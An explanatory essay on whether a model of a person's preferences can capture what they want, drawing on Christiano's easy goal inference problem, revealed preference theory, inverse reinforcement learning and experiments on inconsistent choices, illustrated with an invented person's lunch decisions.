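# Can a model of a person's preferences approximate what that person wants?

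## The question and the terms it needs

A model of a person's preferences is any description that someone else could use to work out what that person would rather have. It can be a ranked list, an equation that scores outcomes, or a program trained on thousands of past decisions. Economists fit such models to purchases, psychologists to answers in experiments, and machine-learning researchers to recorded behaviour and ratings. Philosophers ask whether a person's good depends on what they want now or on what they would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. People act on impulse, forget things, misjudge odds and contradict themselves, so a model that accurately describes what they do may still misrepresent what they want.

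### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to build AI systems that reliably advance human interests), stated the difficulty in its simplest form in a post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He began with a plan for making AI systems serve their users. The system would observe what a user says and does, infer the user's preferences, and then try to improve the world according to those preferences. He found the plan promising, partly because researchers could start on it immediately. But the plan assumes that a human is an imperfect rational agent whose real values an observer can extract.

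To isolate that assumption, Christiano removed every practical obstacle. In his version of the problem, an investigator has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The investigator has to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano thought this problem was wide open, even though its name includes the word "easy".

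The post probably dates from the spring of 2015. Christiano first published it on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, and readers were already arguing over its wording in the comments on Kaj_Sotala's *Concept Safety* (2015), posted on 14 April. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, later republished it in a series on value learning. The archive of GreaterWrong (2018), a site that mirrors the forum LessWrong, lists it under 3 November 2018. Even in the original, Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to produce fairly good predictions of human behaviour, and he was interested in what would still be missing.

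The lookup table is a very generous assumption. *What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah, 2018) describes the kind of data it requires: we could place a person in an arbitrarily complicated simulated world, with false memories of their life so far, and see what they do. The table therefore contains the person's answer to every question that anyone could ask them, including questions about their own wants, so further interviews would add nothing. If the problem is still hard given this table, collecting more data will not make it easy.

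### Maya's lunches, and five definitions

Maya is an invented person whose lunches serve as a test case. She says she wants less sugar. At work she can have cake or salad. She picks cake 80% of the time when the tray of cakes is in view, but salad 70% of the time when she orders in the morning.

Her *policy*, which is Christiano's lookup table, fully describes what she would do after any sequence of observations. The two percentages crudely summarize a small part of it. The full table would split "tray in view" into a huge number of entries, depending on what she had for breakfast, who is standing beside her and how the last meeting went. Some of the apparent randomness in her choices might disappear at that level of detail.

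A *preference ordering* ranks options from better to worse. A *reward function*, which economists call a utility function, gives each outcome or action a number that represents how much the person wants it. These numbers carry information that the ranking lacks. Suppose Maya prefers salad to cake and cake to having no lunch. She can order from a delivery service that brings salad nine times in ten and otherwise leaves her with no lunch, or she can get cake for certain at the canteen. If salad, cake and no lunch score 10, 2 and 0, the delivery is worth 9 on average, well above the cake's 2. If they score 10, 9.5 and 0, the ranking is the same, but the cake is now the better choice. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, changes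 neither the preference ordering nor the optimal behaviour.

Something has to connect what Maya wants with what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann call that connection the *planner*: the process, with all its biases, that turns a reward function into a policy. Writing R for the reward function, p for the planner and π for the policy, they represent a person as a pair (p, R) such that

p(R) = π.

A *decomposition* of a policy is any such pair that reproduces it.

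With suitable numbers, several decompositions yield exactly Maya's 80% and 70%. Perhaps she wants salad more, and her planner gives too much weight to whatever food is in front of her. Perhaps she wants cake more, and in the morning her planner underrates how much she will enjoy it at one o'clock. Or perhaps she wants cake when she can see it and salad when she orders ahead, and her planner occasionally errs. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even a complete policy does not single out one decomposition, so observing more of her choices would not settle which is right.

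### Why a perfect prediction is not enough

A traveller misreads a timetable and waits on the wrong platform. A perfect model of the traveller would predict this mistake, and a machine that used the model to imitate the traveller would wait there too. The traveller would miss the train they wanted to catch, even though the model predicted their behaviour correctly.

An investigator could instead infer a reward function from the behaviour and have a system maximise it with more skill than the person has. Whether this helps depends on what the investigator assumes about the person. If the investigator assumes that people act optimally, the inferred reward function must be one for which their actual behaviour already earns the highest possible score, so a more capable optimiser has nothing to gain. As Shah (2018) summarises in *Alignment Newsletter #31*, a system that maximises such a function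 reproduces human behaviour but does not surpass it. In the traveller's case, the investigator would have to conclude that waiting on the wrong platform was at least as good, by the traveller's own standards, as catching the train.

Imitation is enough for some purposes. If the aim is to drive as well as a good driver, copying one is a sensible method. Christiano was concerned with decisions that should be better than those of the best available human experts, and copying an expert is no use for this unless someone can tell which parts of the expert's behaviour to leave out. An *error model*, which is an assumption about how a person's choices depart from what they want, specifies which behaviour to treat as mistaken and which to keep. Christiano therefore called the error model "the main affair", where others had treated it as an afterthought.

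The error models he found in use were simple. Some allowed for random noise in the observer's record of what the person did. Others assumed noisy rationality, meaning that people choose at random but are more likely to choose better options. He granted that such models work well enough in narrow domains like driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally, but he doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He thought that human decisions come from a messy set of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproductive success, and that there may be no good answer to what a "perfect" human would do. An investigator who asked what the brain is optimising would most likely conclude that it is reproductive success, which is not what Maya means when she talks about what she wants for lunch.

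Learning an error model from data is also difficult. Researchers normally improve a model by checking its predictions against behaviour and keeping the version that predicts better. But two error models can predict all of Maya's moves equally well and still differ in which moves they classify as mistakes, so this check can't show which classification is right.

This last argument is very persuasive, because if accuracy is the only test, a perfect copy passes it, mistakes included. Christiano also claims, without proof, that writing down a model of human imperfections is probably no easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. This may be too pessimistic for many uses. A rough error model that caught only the most serious mistakes could still be useful, as his own concession about narrow domains suggests.

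### What the model is supposed to approximate

The phrase "what that person wants" leaves the target open. The target might be only Maya's choices, in which case a model only has to get the two percentages, and more detailed versions of them, right. It might be what she wants today, given what she knows today, whether or not she acts on it. Or it might be what she would want after an *idealisation procedure*, a specified change to her, such as more information or longer reflection, after which someone reads off her preferences. (Some philosophers picture the improved Maya as an ideal advisor to the actual one.) Christiano's *AI alignment topics*, an undated list of research questions, separates the last two targets, with one entry for the easy goal inference problem and another for what humans would decide if they "thought much longer / better".

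Maya's present and idealised wants could differ in either direction. She might want cake today but stop wanting it once she understood what the sugar was doing to her. Or she might want salad today but want the cake after looking into the evidence and deciding that her worry about sugar was overblown.

Another question is whether there is anything definite to approximate. Christiano suspected that progress in cognitive science was more likely to show that the question of what people really value is not well defined than to answer it. In the discussion under his post on ambitious value learning, Shah addressed the common objection that people contradict themselves too often to have a true utility function. He replied that one could in principle rank all the sequences of actions a person might take, pick the best, and find a utility function that makes that sequence optimal. A commenter answered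 that "best" is as obscure as "true", because whoever drew up the ranking would face many difficult judgement calls and could never be sure they had made no mistakes. The commenter has a point, since Shah's construction shows that a utility function exists once there is a ranking, and the doubt was about where the ranking comes from.

The same doubt arises for idealised wants. Suppose Maya spends a month reading about nutrition and thinking about her life, and then prefers salad. On one view, her verdict *tracks* what she wanted all along. It is good evidence of that, better than her grab at the tray, but it could be wrong. On the other view, her verdict *constitutes* what she wants. The fact that she would reach it under these conditions makes it true that she wants salad, so there is no earlier fact for it to get wrong. The difference matters in practice if a second month, just as well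 designed, would have left her preferring cake. On the tracking view, at least one of the months would have misled her. Someone who holds the constituting view must explain why only one month counts, or accept that her wants on this point are unsettled.

### What counts as success

People also judge preference models by different standards. The simplest is whether the model predicts the person's choices. A stricter one is whether it ranks the options in the order the person wants them. If somebody is going to order Maya's lunch, the standard that matters to her is whether acting on the model leads to good results. *Regret* is the value lost by not acting in the best way available.

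A small calculation shows how much prediction and results can differ. Suppose Maya chooses half her lunches with the tray in view and half by morning order, and that the lunch she wants is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. Three rules for ordering on her behalf compare as follows.

| Rule for ordering | Share of her own choices it matches | Average regret if she wants salad | Average regret if she wants cake | Average regret if her want varies with the occasion |
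|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake when the tray is in view, salad in the morning | 75% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always salad | 45% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always cake | 55% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

If she always wants the same lunch, whichever it is, the rule that best matches her choices gives her the wrong one half the time. "Always salad" matches her choices worst of the three rules, but it gives her the right lunch every time if salad is what she wants. Each rule is right every time under one account of what she wants, and we can't tell from the column of matches which account is true.

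A correct ranking does not guarantee good results either. In the delivery service example, someone who knew how Maya ranked salad, cake and no lunch, but not how much she preferred one to another, could still have placed the wrong order.

One way to choose between the columns is to listen to Maya, who has said that she wants less sugar. Her remark favours the salad column only if what she says is a better guide to what she wants than what she chooses to eat. A commenter on Shah's post made a similar but broader proposal, which was to learn first how people say they want their lives to go and then use that to work out the rest. Shah replied that this assumes an error model in which anything people do may be a mistake except what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thought this error model was better than most but could still be wrong. For instance, people might ask to be left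 alone to work out their values when they would have been better off hearing an AI system's arguments.

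## What consistent choices reveal

Inferring preferences is easiest when a person never contradicts herself and the observer knows every option she turned down. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed starting from what people buy. Economists at the time explained purchases by utility, which nobody could measure with much confidence. Under Samuelson's approach, which economists call *revealed preference*, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the one she bought. She is consistent if she never buys the second basket when she could have afforded the first.

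### Afriat's theorem

Suppose Maya spends £20 a week on cakes and salads. In the first week a cake costs £2 and a salad £4, and she buys 2 cakes and 4 salads. In the second week the prices swap, and she buys 1 cake and 8 salads. Her first basket would have cost only £16 at the second week's prices, so she could have bought it again but chose the second basket instead. Her purchases therefore rank the second basket above the first. Her choice in the first week doesn't contradict that ranking, because the second basket would have cost £34 then, which she could not afford. If she had bought 4 cakes and 2 salads in the second week, she would have failed Samuelson's test, because each basket would have cost £16 in the week she bought the other.

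With more than two baskets, a contradiction can take the form of a loop: she reveals a preference for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids any loop in which at least one of the rejected baskets was strictly cheaper than the one she bought. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, survey results based on GARP, beginning with a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967. Afriat showed that a finite record of purchases and prices satisfies GARP if and only if there is a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function under which every purchase was the best the shopper could afford. Someone who maximises such a function will clearly avoid these loops. It is more surprising that avoiding them is enough to guarantee that such a function exists.

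The proof builds the function. It gives each purchase t a score uₜ and a positive number λₜ, which works as the value of an extra pound in that week, so that for every pair of purchases

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ),

where xₜ is the basket and pₜ the list of prices. For Maya's two weeks, if we set both λs to 1, the inequalities require the second basket to score at least 4 and at most 14 more than the first. Any number in that range fits her purchases. They fix which basket she prefers but leave the size of the preference open. *Revealed Rationality* makes the general point: that 2026 paper notes that many different utility functions may be consistent with the same finite dataset. Any transformation that keeps the order of the scores will also do, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out.

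Even the order may have gaps. If Maya had bought 6 cakes and 2 salads in the first week and 2 cakes and 6 salads in the second, each basket would have cost £28 in the other week, and her choices would not have shown how she ranked the two. The appendix to *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) explains that when purchases leave a pair unranked, we can always find a preference that fits the data and ranks the pair whichever way we like. Watching her shop at more prices would fill in more of the order.

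Afriat's theorem also needs an assumption about what people want. As Dziewulski and colleagues observe, a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets could buy anything, so a constant utility function fits every possible record of purchases. The theorem rules this out by assuming that for any basket, some slightly different one would be better. Hardly anyone would object to that assumption for groceries, but the investigator has to make it because the purchases can't establish it.

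Maya's lunches at work do not meet the theorem's conditions. She sometimes picks cake and sometimes salad when offered the same two options, so she would fail a strict consistency test within a few days unless she were indifferent between them. An investigator can learn from her choices only with a method that tolerates some randomness.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and its programmers usually supply the reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) formulated the problem for a Markov decision process in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A Markov decision process describes a situation as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state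 and action, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries to maximise the expected discounted sum of its rewards.

Ng and Russell assumed that the observed policy was optimal and then described every reward function for which this would be true. Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the condition for rewards that depend only on the state. If the person chooses action a* in state s, then for every other action a

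Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where each sum runs over the possible next states s′ and V(s′) is the value of carrying on with the same policy from there. In other words, the chosen action must lead on average to a future at least as good as any other action would.

A reward function that gives every state the same score meets this condition for any behaviour, just as a constant utility function fits any record of purchases. Ng and Russell therefore needed a rule for picking one reward function from the many that fit. They chose the one under which the observed behaviour beat its alternatives by the widest margin, according to Rawat and Rust's survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This gives a definite answer, but it's hard to see why a real person's reward function should be the one this rule picks. Later researchers objected that real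 demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and moved to models that give every action some probability.

### Noisy rationality and Maya's lunches

The usual model of this kind is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person takes action a is proportional to exp(β V(a)), where V(a) is the value of the action, including whatever it leads to. Written in full,

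P(a) = exp(β V(a)) / Σ exp(β V(b)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to choosing the best action every time. If we divide the probability of one action by that of another and take the natural logarithm, we get

log [P(a) / P(b)] = β (V(a) − V(b)).

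The left side is the *log-odds* of a against b, which an observer can estimate by counting choices. With β set to 1, it equals the difference in value.

| Lunches in the record | Share of cake | Log-odds of cake against salad |
|---|---|---|
| Tray in view | 80% | 1.39 |
| Ordered in the morning | 30% | −0.85 |
| Equal numbers of both, pooled | 55% | 0.20 |

Maya's choices imply that cake is worth 1.39 more than salad when the tray is in view, and that salad is worth 0.85 more than cake when she chooses in the morning. An investigator who pooled these choices would conclude that she has a mild preference for cake, worth 0.20, which she shows in neither setting. Observing thousands more lunches would not correct this estimate, only make the investigator more certain of it.

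Changing β would not help either. If Maya has one fixed preference and β is positive, she must choose her preferred lunch more often than the other in both settings, even if β differs between them. The formula allows for random slips, but her choices shift systematically with whether she can see the cake. If the investigator let the value of cake depend on the setting, the model would match both percentages exactly, but neither pattern would count as a mistake.

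The formula also leaves open where the randomness comes from. Economists derived it by assuming that the person always picks what is best for her at that moment but knows things the observer doesn't, such as how much she ate for breakfast. Rawat and Rust explain that if these hidden influences follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, then to the observer her choices have exactly the probabilities above. Some machine learning researchers instead treat the same randomness as error.

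The two readings predict the same lunches but support different advice. The averages below count salad as worth 0 and include only lunches with the tray in view. If Maya's salads on those days are errors, a colleague who always handed her cake would raise the average value of her lunch from 1.11 to 1.39. If she picked salad for reasons of her own, the colleague would lower it from 1.61 to 1.39.

### Why β and the size of a preference cannot be separated

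The formula depends only on the product of β and value. If β is 1, Maya's choices with the tray in view imply that cake's value is 1.39 higher. If β is 2, the difference is 0.69, and if β is 0.5, it is 2.77. All three predict that she chooses cake 80% of the time, so observing more lunches could not show which is right.

This hardly matters when we are only choosing lunches for Maya, since the order of the options stays the same, but it matters when we compare people. Suppose a colleague takes cake 95% of the time when the tray is in view, which gives log-odds of 2.94. He may want cake about twice as much as Maya does, or he may want it about as much but choose more reliably, with about twice her β. Someone deciding who should have the last slice would need to know which explanation is right.

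### What more environments can settle

Rescaling the rewards is harmless when only the best action matters, but other differences between reward functions can go unnoticed in one environment and cause errors in another. Suppose Maya walks down a corridor to a salad bar. One reward function gives her a point for eating the salad and nothing for the walk. Another gives her a point for turning into the corridor and nothing for the salad. Both predict that she will take the corridor. If the canteen staff then move the salad bar to another floor and put a cake stand in its place, someone using the second function would still send her down the corridor.

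Rawat and Rust give the general form of this ambiguity. Let h be any function that assigns a number to each state, and let γ be the discount factor. Then the reward function

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

produces the same behaviour as r. It adds a bonus for reaching a state and takes the bonus back when the person leaves, so over time the additions cancel. In the example, h is 1 at the salad bar and 0 elsewhere. The cancellation relies on the probabilities P of the original environment, and when those change, r and r′ can recommend different actions.

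The remedy is to observe the person in other environments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an experimenter who chooses the environments. If the experimenter can choose any environment, a small number is enough to remove the ambiguity that comes from having seen too little behaviour. If the choice is restricted, simply picking the most informative environment at each step still comes close to the best the experimenter could do.

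Two environments are sometimes enough to identify a reward function up to an added constant. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, considered noisily rational agents who share a reward function but face different transition probabilities or discount the future differently. If the environments differ in the right way, at most one reward function fits both agents, up to that constant. Rolland and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this happens exactly when the equations from the two environments together leave only the constant undetermined. These results recover the size of the rewards as well as their order, but only because they assume a value for β, which sets the amount of noise.

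Maya's two settings resemble the case in which nothing fits. No fixed pair of values for cake and salad gives both 80% cake at the tray and 70% salad in the morning. An investigator who kept the settings apart would learn that some assumption was false, perhaps that her wants are the same in both settings, or perhaps the one about how she turns wants into choices.

Rawat and Rust's survey of August 2026 covers inverse reinforcement learning and *dynamic discrete choice*, the branch of econometrics that works on the same problem. They conclude that, without further restrictions, behaviour does not determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor. There are too many unknowns to solve for. With ten states and two actions, a policy consists of 10 independent probabilities, while by their formula the rewards, beliefs and discount factor involve 211 unknowns.

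Econometricians use assumptions to choose among reward functions that fit the same behaviour. They may assume that the reward function has a simple form with few parameters, or that they already know the reward of one *anchor* action in every state. One study of readers of serialised fiction, for instance, set the reward for quitting the story at zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if the anchor is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly, and predictions about new circumstances may fail. Some of these predictions hold under every reward function that fits, so partial knowledge of the rewards is still useful.

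These methods can work very well in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a project that improved the quality of Google Maps' recommended routes by 16–24% by fitting a model of route preferences to 110 million trips. They also cite structural models that were fitted to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. This is strong evidence that inferred rewards can be useful beyond the data they were inferred from. However, route choice is the kind of narrow domain in which Christiano granted that simple error models work.

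### People who are still learning what they like

All these methods assume the person already knows the value of her options. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, May 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and experiences the reward. A predictor sees the choices but not the rewards, and tries to work out the reward function.

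A *no-regret learner* is one whose average regret per choice falls towards zero as the choices accumulate. To find this learner's best action, a predictor can simply assume at each step that the learner's last choice is best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the predictor's total regret from acting on this assumption is at most 1 more than the bound on the learner's total regret.

Consistent choices don't reveal the sizes of the rewards. Suppose Maya moves to a firm whose canteen serves soup, curry and pasta, and she orders soup every day. She has no regret if soup is worth 1 and the others nothing, or if all three are worth a third. The difference would matter if the soup ran out, because she should walk to another café in the first case but could happily eat curry in the second. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a pair of reward functions like this to prove that no prediction method can guarantee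 an average error that shrinks to zero, however many choices it is given.

The predictor has better prospects if the learner is noisily rational and her estimates of the rewards converge on the truth. It can then apply the log-odds method to the running frequencies of her choices. If she learns fast enough, the average error shrinks over time, even though her early choices reflected mistaken estimates. This works because she sometimes picks the worse options, and picks them less often the worse they are. If she always chose perfectly, her choices would reveal less about the strength of her preferences.

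That guarantee depends heavily on the model of the learner. The recovered rewards are proportional to 1/β, so the predictor must know β in advance, and the error bound loosens as the person's least frequent choice becomes rarer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also say that their noisy learner does not capture the limits of human rationality, because she would have to estimate the values of her options perfectly to follow the formula exactly. The negative result still holds for a learner who settles on a favourite.

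### Choices depend on beliefs

So far the observer has described the options correctly and assumed the person sees them the same way. Suppose salad is worth 10 to Maya and no lunch is worth 0. She is indifferent between getting cake for sure and using a delivery service that brings salad 95% of the time and nothing otherwise. An observer who knew the service's record would conclude that cake is worth 9.5 to her. But if she believes the service is only 60% reliable, cake is worth 6 to her.

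In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that the notion of revealed preference is unclear and that economists should abandon it. He thought economists were right to want testable theories but wrong to infer that they must avoid all mention of unobservable mental states. He found the mistake especially clear in game theory, where a player's choice depends on what she expects the others to do. If Maya goes to the canteen to meet a friend who has gone to the park, her choice does not show that she would rather eat alone there than join her friend.

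The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen raised a similar problem for tests of consistency. His example is a guest who would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea rather than go home, but who goes home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest could have tea or go home both times, so by Samuelson's standard he is inconsistent. But the offer of cocaine changes what he believes about the host, and therefore what staying for tea would involve. We can't tell whether he contradicted himself without knowing what he thought he was choosing.

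One reply is that preferences are just patterns of choice. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call this view behaviourism and describe it as the dominant orthodoxy in economics. It is attractive because an economist forecasting demand for salad can test a pattern of choices without settling what goes on in shoppers' heads. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, discusses the objection from belief and another from causality, which is that if a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices, it is hard to see how it could cause them. Behaviourism has a more immediate drawback for the question of what Maya wants, because it leaves no room for her to choose something she doesn't want and so cannot help anyone tell her wants from her mistakes.

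Econometricians more often accept that beliefs matter and make an assumption about them. Under *rational expectations*, people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, which the investigator can estimate from data. This is plausible for a commuter who has driven the same road for years, but much less so for someone choosing a career. Rawat and Rust call it a strong assumption and add that methods that avoid explicitly modelling the environment still rely on it.

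When researchers already know what people want, they can also use choices to infer what people believe. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. Because there is little doubt about what a professional server wants, the study could assume that a server values winning the game at 1 and losing it at 0. With that assumption and some restrictions on the form that beliefs could take, the researchers inferred what servers believed about their chances with different serves. They concluded that distorted beliefs explained the players' suboptimal choices.

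An investigator with Christiano's lookup table could measure Maya's beliefs separately by looking up which bets she would take. If she would rather win £10 when the delivery arrives than win £10 when a fair coin lands heads, she presumably thinks the delivery is more likely than not to arrive. The inference requires only that she prefers more money to less, doesn't otherwise care which event pays out, and bets according to her beliefs. This method answers much of Hausman's objection, because it lets the investigator allow for a mislabelled muffin or an unreliable delivery service. Her bets would not explain her lunches at work, where she knows what is on the tray and what she could have ordered instead. I find no comparable method for measuring preferences in the economists' replies.

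## How human choices are inconsistent, and which inconsistencies people correct

Maya picks cake when she can see it and salad when she orders ahead, and no fixed pair of values for the two lunches explains both habits. Since the 1960s, psychologists and economists have found many patterns like hers by giving people the same options at different times, in different words or with different kinds of questions. One way to resolve such a conflict is to show it to the person and see which choice she takes back, and several research groups have tried this.

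### Snacks, bets and prices

The closest match to Maya's lunches is an experiment that Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen published in 1998. They offered employees at firms in Amsterdam a free snack for the following week, either healthy, such as an apple, or unhealthy, such as a chocolate bar. When the researchers returned with the snacks, they let people choose again. In the comparison that other researchers quote most often, 74% chose a healthy snack in advance, but 70% chose an unhealthy one on the day. People who were hungry when they chose in advance picked more unhealthy snacks, although current hunger is a poor guide to hunger a week later.

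Random slips would not produce a shift this large in one direction. But as with Maya's lunches, we can't tell from the choices alone which of them was the mistake.

Other experiments keep the timing the same and change the question. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people to choose between two bets and later to price each one separately. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a small win, and the other offered a lower chance of a large win. In a typical pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. People who had chosen the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first of the three experiments they published in 1971, 73% of the 173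 participants did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet.

They proposed that people use a different mental shortcut for each task. When people set a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little, so a $16 prize pulls the price up. When they choose, they focus more on the odds. As a result, someone could pay $8 for the risky bet, swap it for the safe one, sell that for $4, and end up $4 poorer with neither bet.

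The economists David Grether and Charles Plott openly set out to discredit this result as a finding about economic behaviour. In 1979 they repeated the experiment with real payments and controls for the explanations an economist would think of first, but the reversals persisted. When participants played for money and chose the safer bet, they put a higher price on the riskier one 70% of the time. When they chose the riskier bet, they made the opposite reversal only 13% of the time. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman later traced about two thirds of the reversals they studied to overpricing of the riskier bet. If they were right, the choices here are more trustworthy than the prices.

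The price a person will pay can also depend on a number unrelated to the product. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) asked 55 students whether they would buy items such as wine, chocolates and a keyboard for a sum equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy. Students with numbers above the median offered 57% to 107% more than the others, depending on the item. Yet more than 95% of the students priced the keyboard above a computer trackball, so their prices were in a sensible order even though the general level was arbitrary. Later attempts to repeat the effect have had mixed results, and Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found only very weak effects. The original percentages therefore probably overstate the typical effect.

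In their best-known framing experiment, from 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose a response to a disease expected to kill 600. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group read the same options in terms of deaths: 400 people would die, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would. Only 22% chose the certain option. If the two groups were alike, at least half would have answered differently under the other wording. The Many Labs project, which repeated classic psychology experiments at 36 sites, found the effect again in 2014, at roughly half its original size.

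Even here, people may not have contradicted themselves. As with Sen's tea guest, that depends on what they thought they were choosing. The psychologist David Mandel pointed out that "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be saved. When he specified that exactly 200 would be saved or exactly 400 would die, the framing effect disappeared in his data.

### Are preferences ever circular?

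Circular preferences, which GARP forbids, are a more serious problem for a preference model than preferences that shift between settings. They break *transitivity*, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

Tversky tried to produce such circles in 1969 with five bets. The first gave a 7/24 chance of winning $5. Each later bet raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, so the fifth gave an 11/24 chance of $4. He drew the chances as slices of a disc, which made neighbouring bets look almost equally likely to win. He expected people to choose the bigger prize when they compared neighbours but the better odds when they compared the first bet with the last. From 18 students he selected eight who had shown this tendency in a preliminary session, and had them choose between each pair 20 times. For most of the eight, the choices they made most often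 formed a circle.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that this evidence was much weaker than it looked. Suppose Maya ranks lunches soup, salad, cake on a third of days; salad, cake, soup on another third; and cake, soup, salad on the rest. Her preferences are never circular on any single day. But over a year she picks soup over salad, salad over cake, and cake over soup, each two thirds of the time. An investigator who looked only at her majority choices would wrongly conclude that her preferences were circular.

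There is a limit to how much this can explain. If every daily ranking is transitive, then for any three options

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

Maya's lunches only just meet the condition, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. If she made each of the three choices 80% of the time, the left side would be 1.4, and changing moods could not explain her behaviour. Regenwetter and colleagues applied tests like this to Tversky's data and their own new data, and found that varying transitive rankings could explain nearly all of it. Michael Birnbaum, another psychologist, objected that they looked only at how often people made each choice. A person whose preferences really are circular some of the time can produce frequencies that pass the test, so researchers should also check which choices occur together.

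On this evidence, stable circular preferences seem uncommon, at least for simple bets. That helps anyone fitting a preference model, but a person whose ranking changes from day to day still has no single ranking for the model to recover.

### Arguing with people about their choices

In 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais gave the statistician Leonard Savage a pair of hypothetical choices, and Savage's answers violated a principle of his own theory of rational choice. This led researchers to ask, for the first time, whether people regard their inconsistencies as mistakes. In a version of Allais's choices with 100 lottery tickets, the bets pay as follows.

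| Bet | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| B | nothing | £5 million | £1 million |
| C | £1 million | £1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | £5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B but D to C. Within each pair, tickets 12–100 pay the same under either bet, so by Savage's *sure-thing principle* they should not affect the choice. Without those tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who takes A should also take C. Allais thought it perfectly reasonable to take A and D, because A offers certainty and C does not. Savage, on reflection, changed his own answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

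In 1974, Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They gave 29 people a problem of this kind, showed each an argument against their choices, and asked them to choose again. Violating the principle remained the most common response. The sample was small and no money was at stake, but a later experiment with 147 people and real payments had a similar result. The violation rate was about 41% both before and after people read an argument.

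Although the total stayed stable, many people switched. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of the 60 people who had violated the principle accepted it, and after reading Allais's, 33 of the 87 who had followed it abandoned it. Some might have switched anyway, since people often answer the same question differently the second time. Even so, an investigator who had shown everyone only Savage's argument could easily have concluded that the violations were mistakes.

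### Letting people choose between their choices and their rules

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tried not to preach to their participants. They first asked 110 people, mostly Ohio State University undergraduates, which of several rules they wanted their choices to follow. If a participant accepted a rule, the researchers could use it to make a choice for her that counted for real money. Otherwise, she would make that choice herself. The rules included transitivity and five others from standard decision theory. To test whether people would accept any rule, the researchers also included the opposite of each one, such as "if A is preferred to B and B to C, then C is preferred to A".

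Participants accepted the standard rules about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time. They then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked because earlier participants tended to break the rules on them. Accepting a rule did not help people follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

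Finally, each participant saw her conflicts on screen, with the rule beside the choices that broke it. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. The table gives the percentage of conflicts that ended each way, except for a few cases in which people did both or changed their choices without removing the conflict.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
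|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice when the question is repeated | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| If two bets share a part, swapping that part for another shared part changes nothing | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| If you prefer A to B, still prefer it when both are mixed equally with C | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
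| Take the bet with better chances at every level of prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
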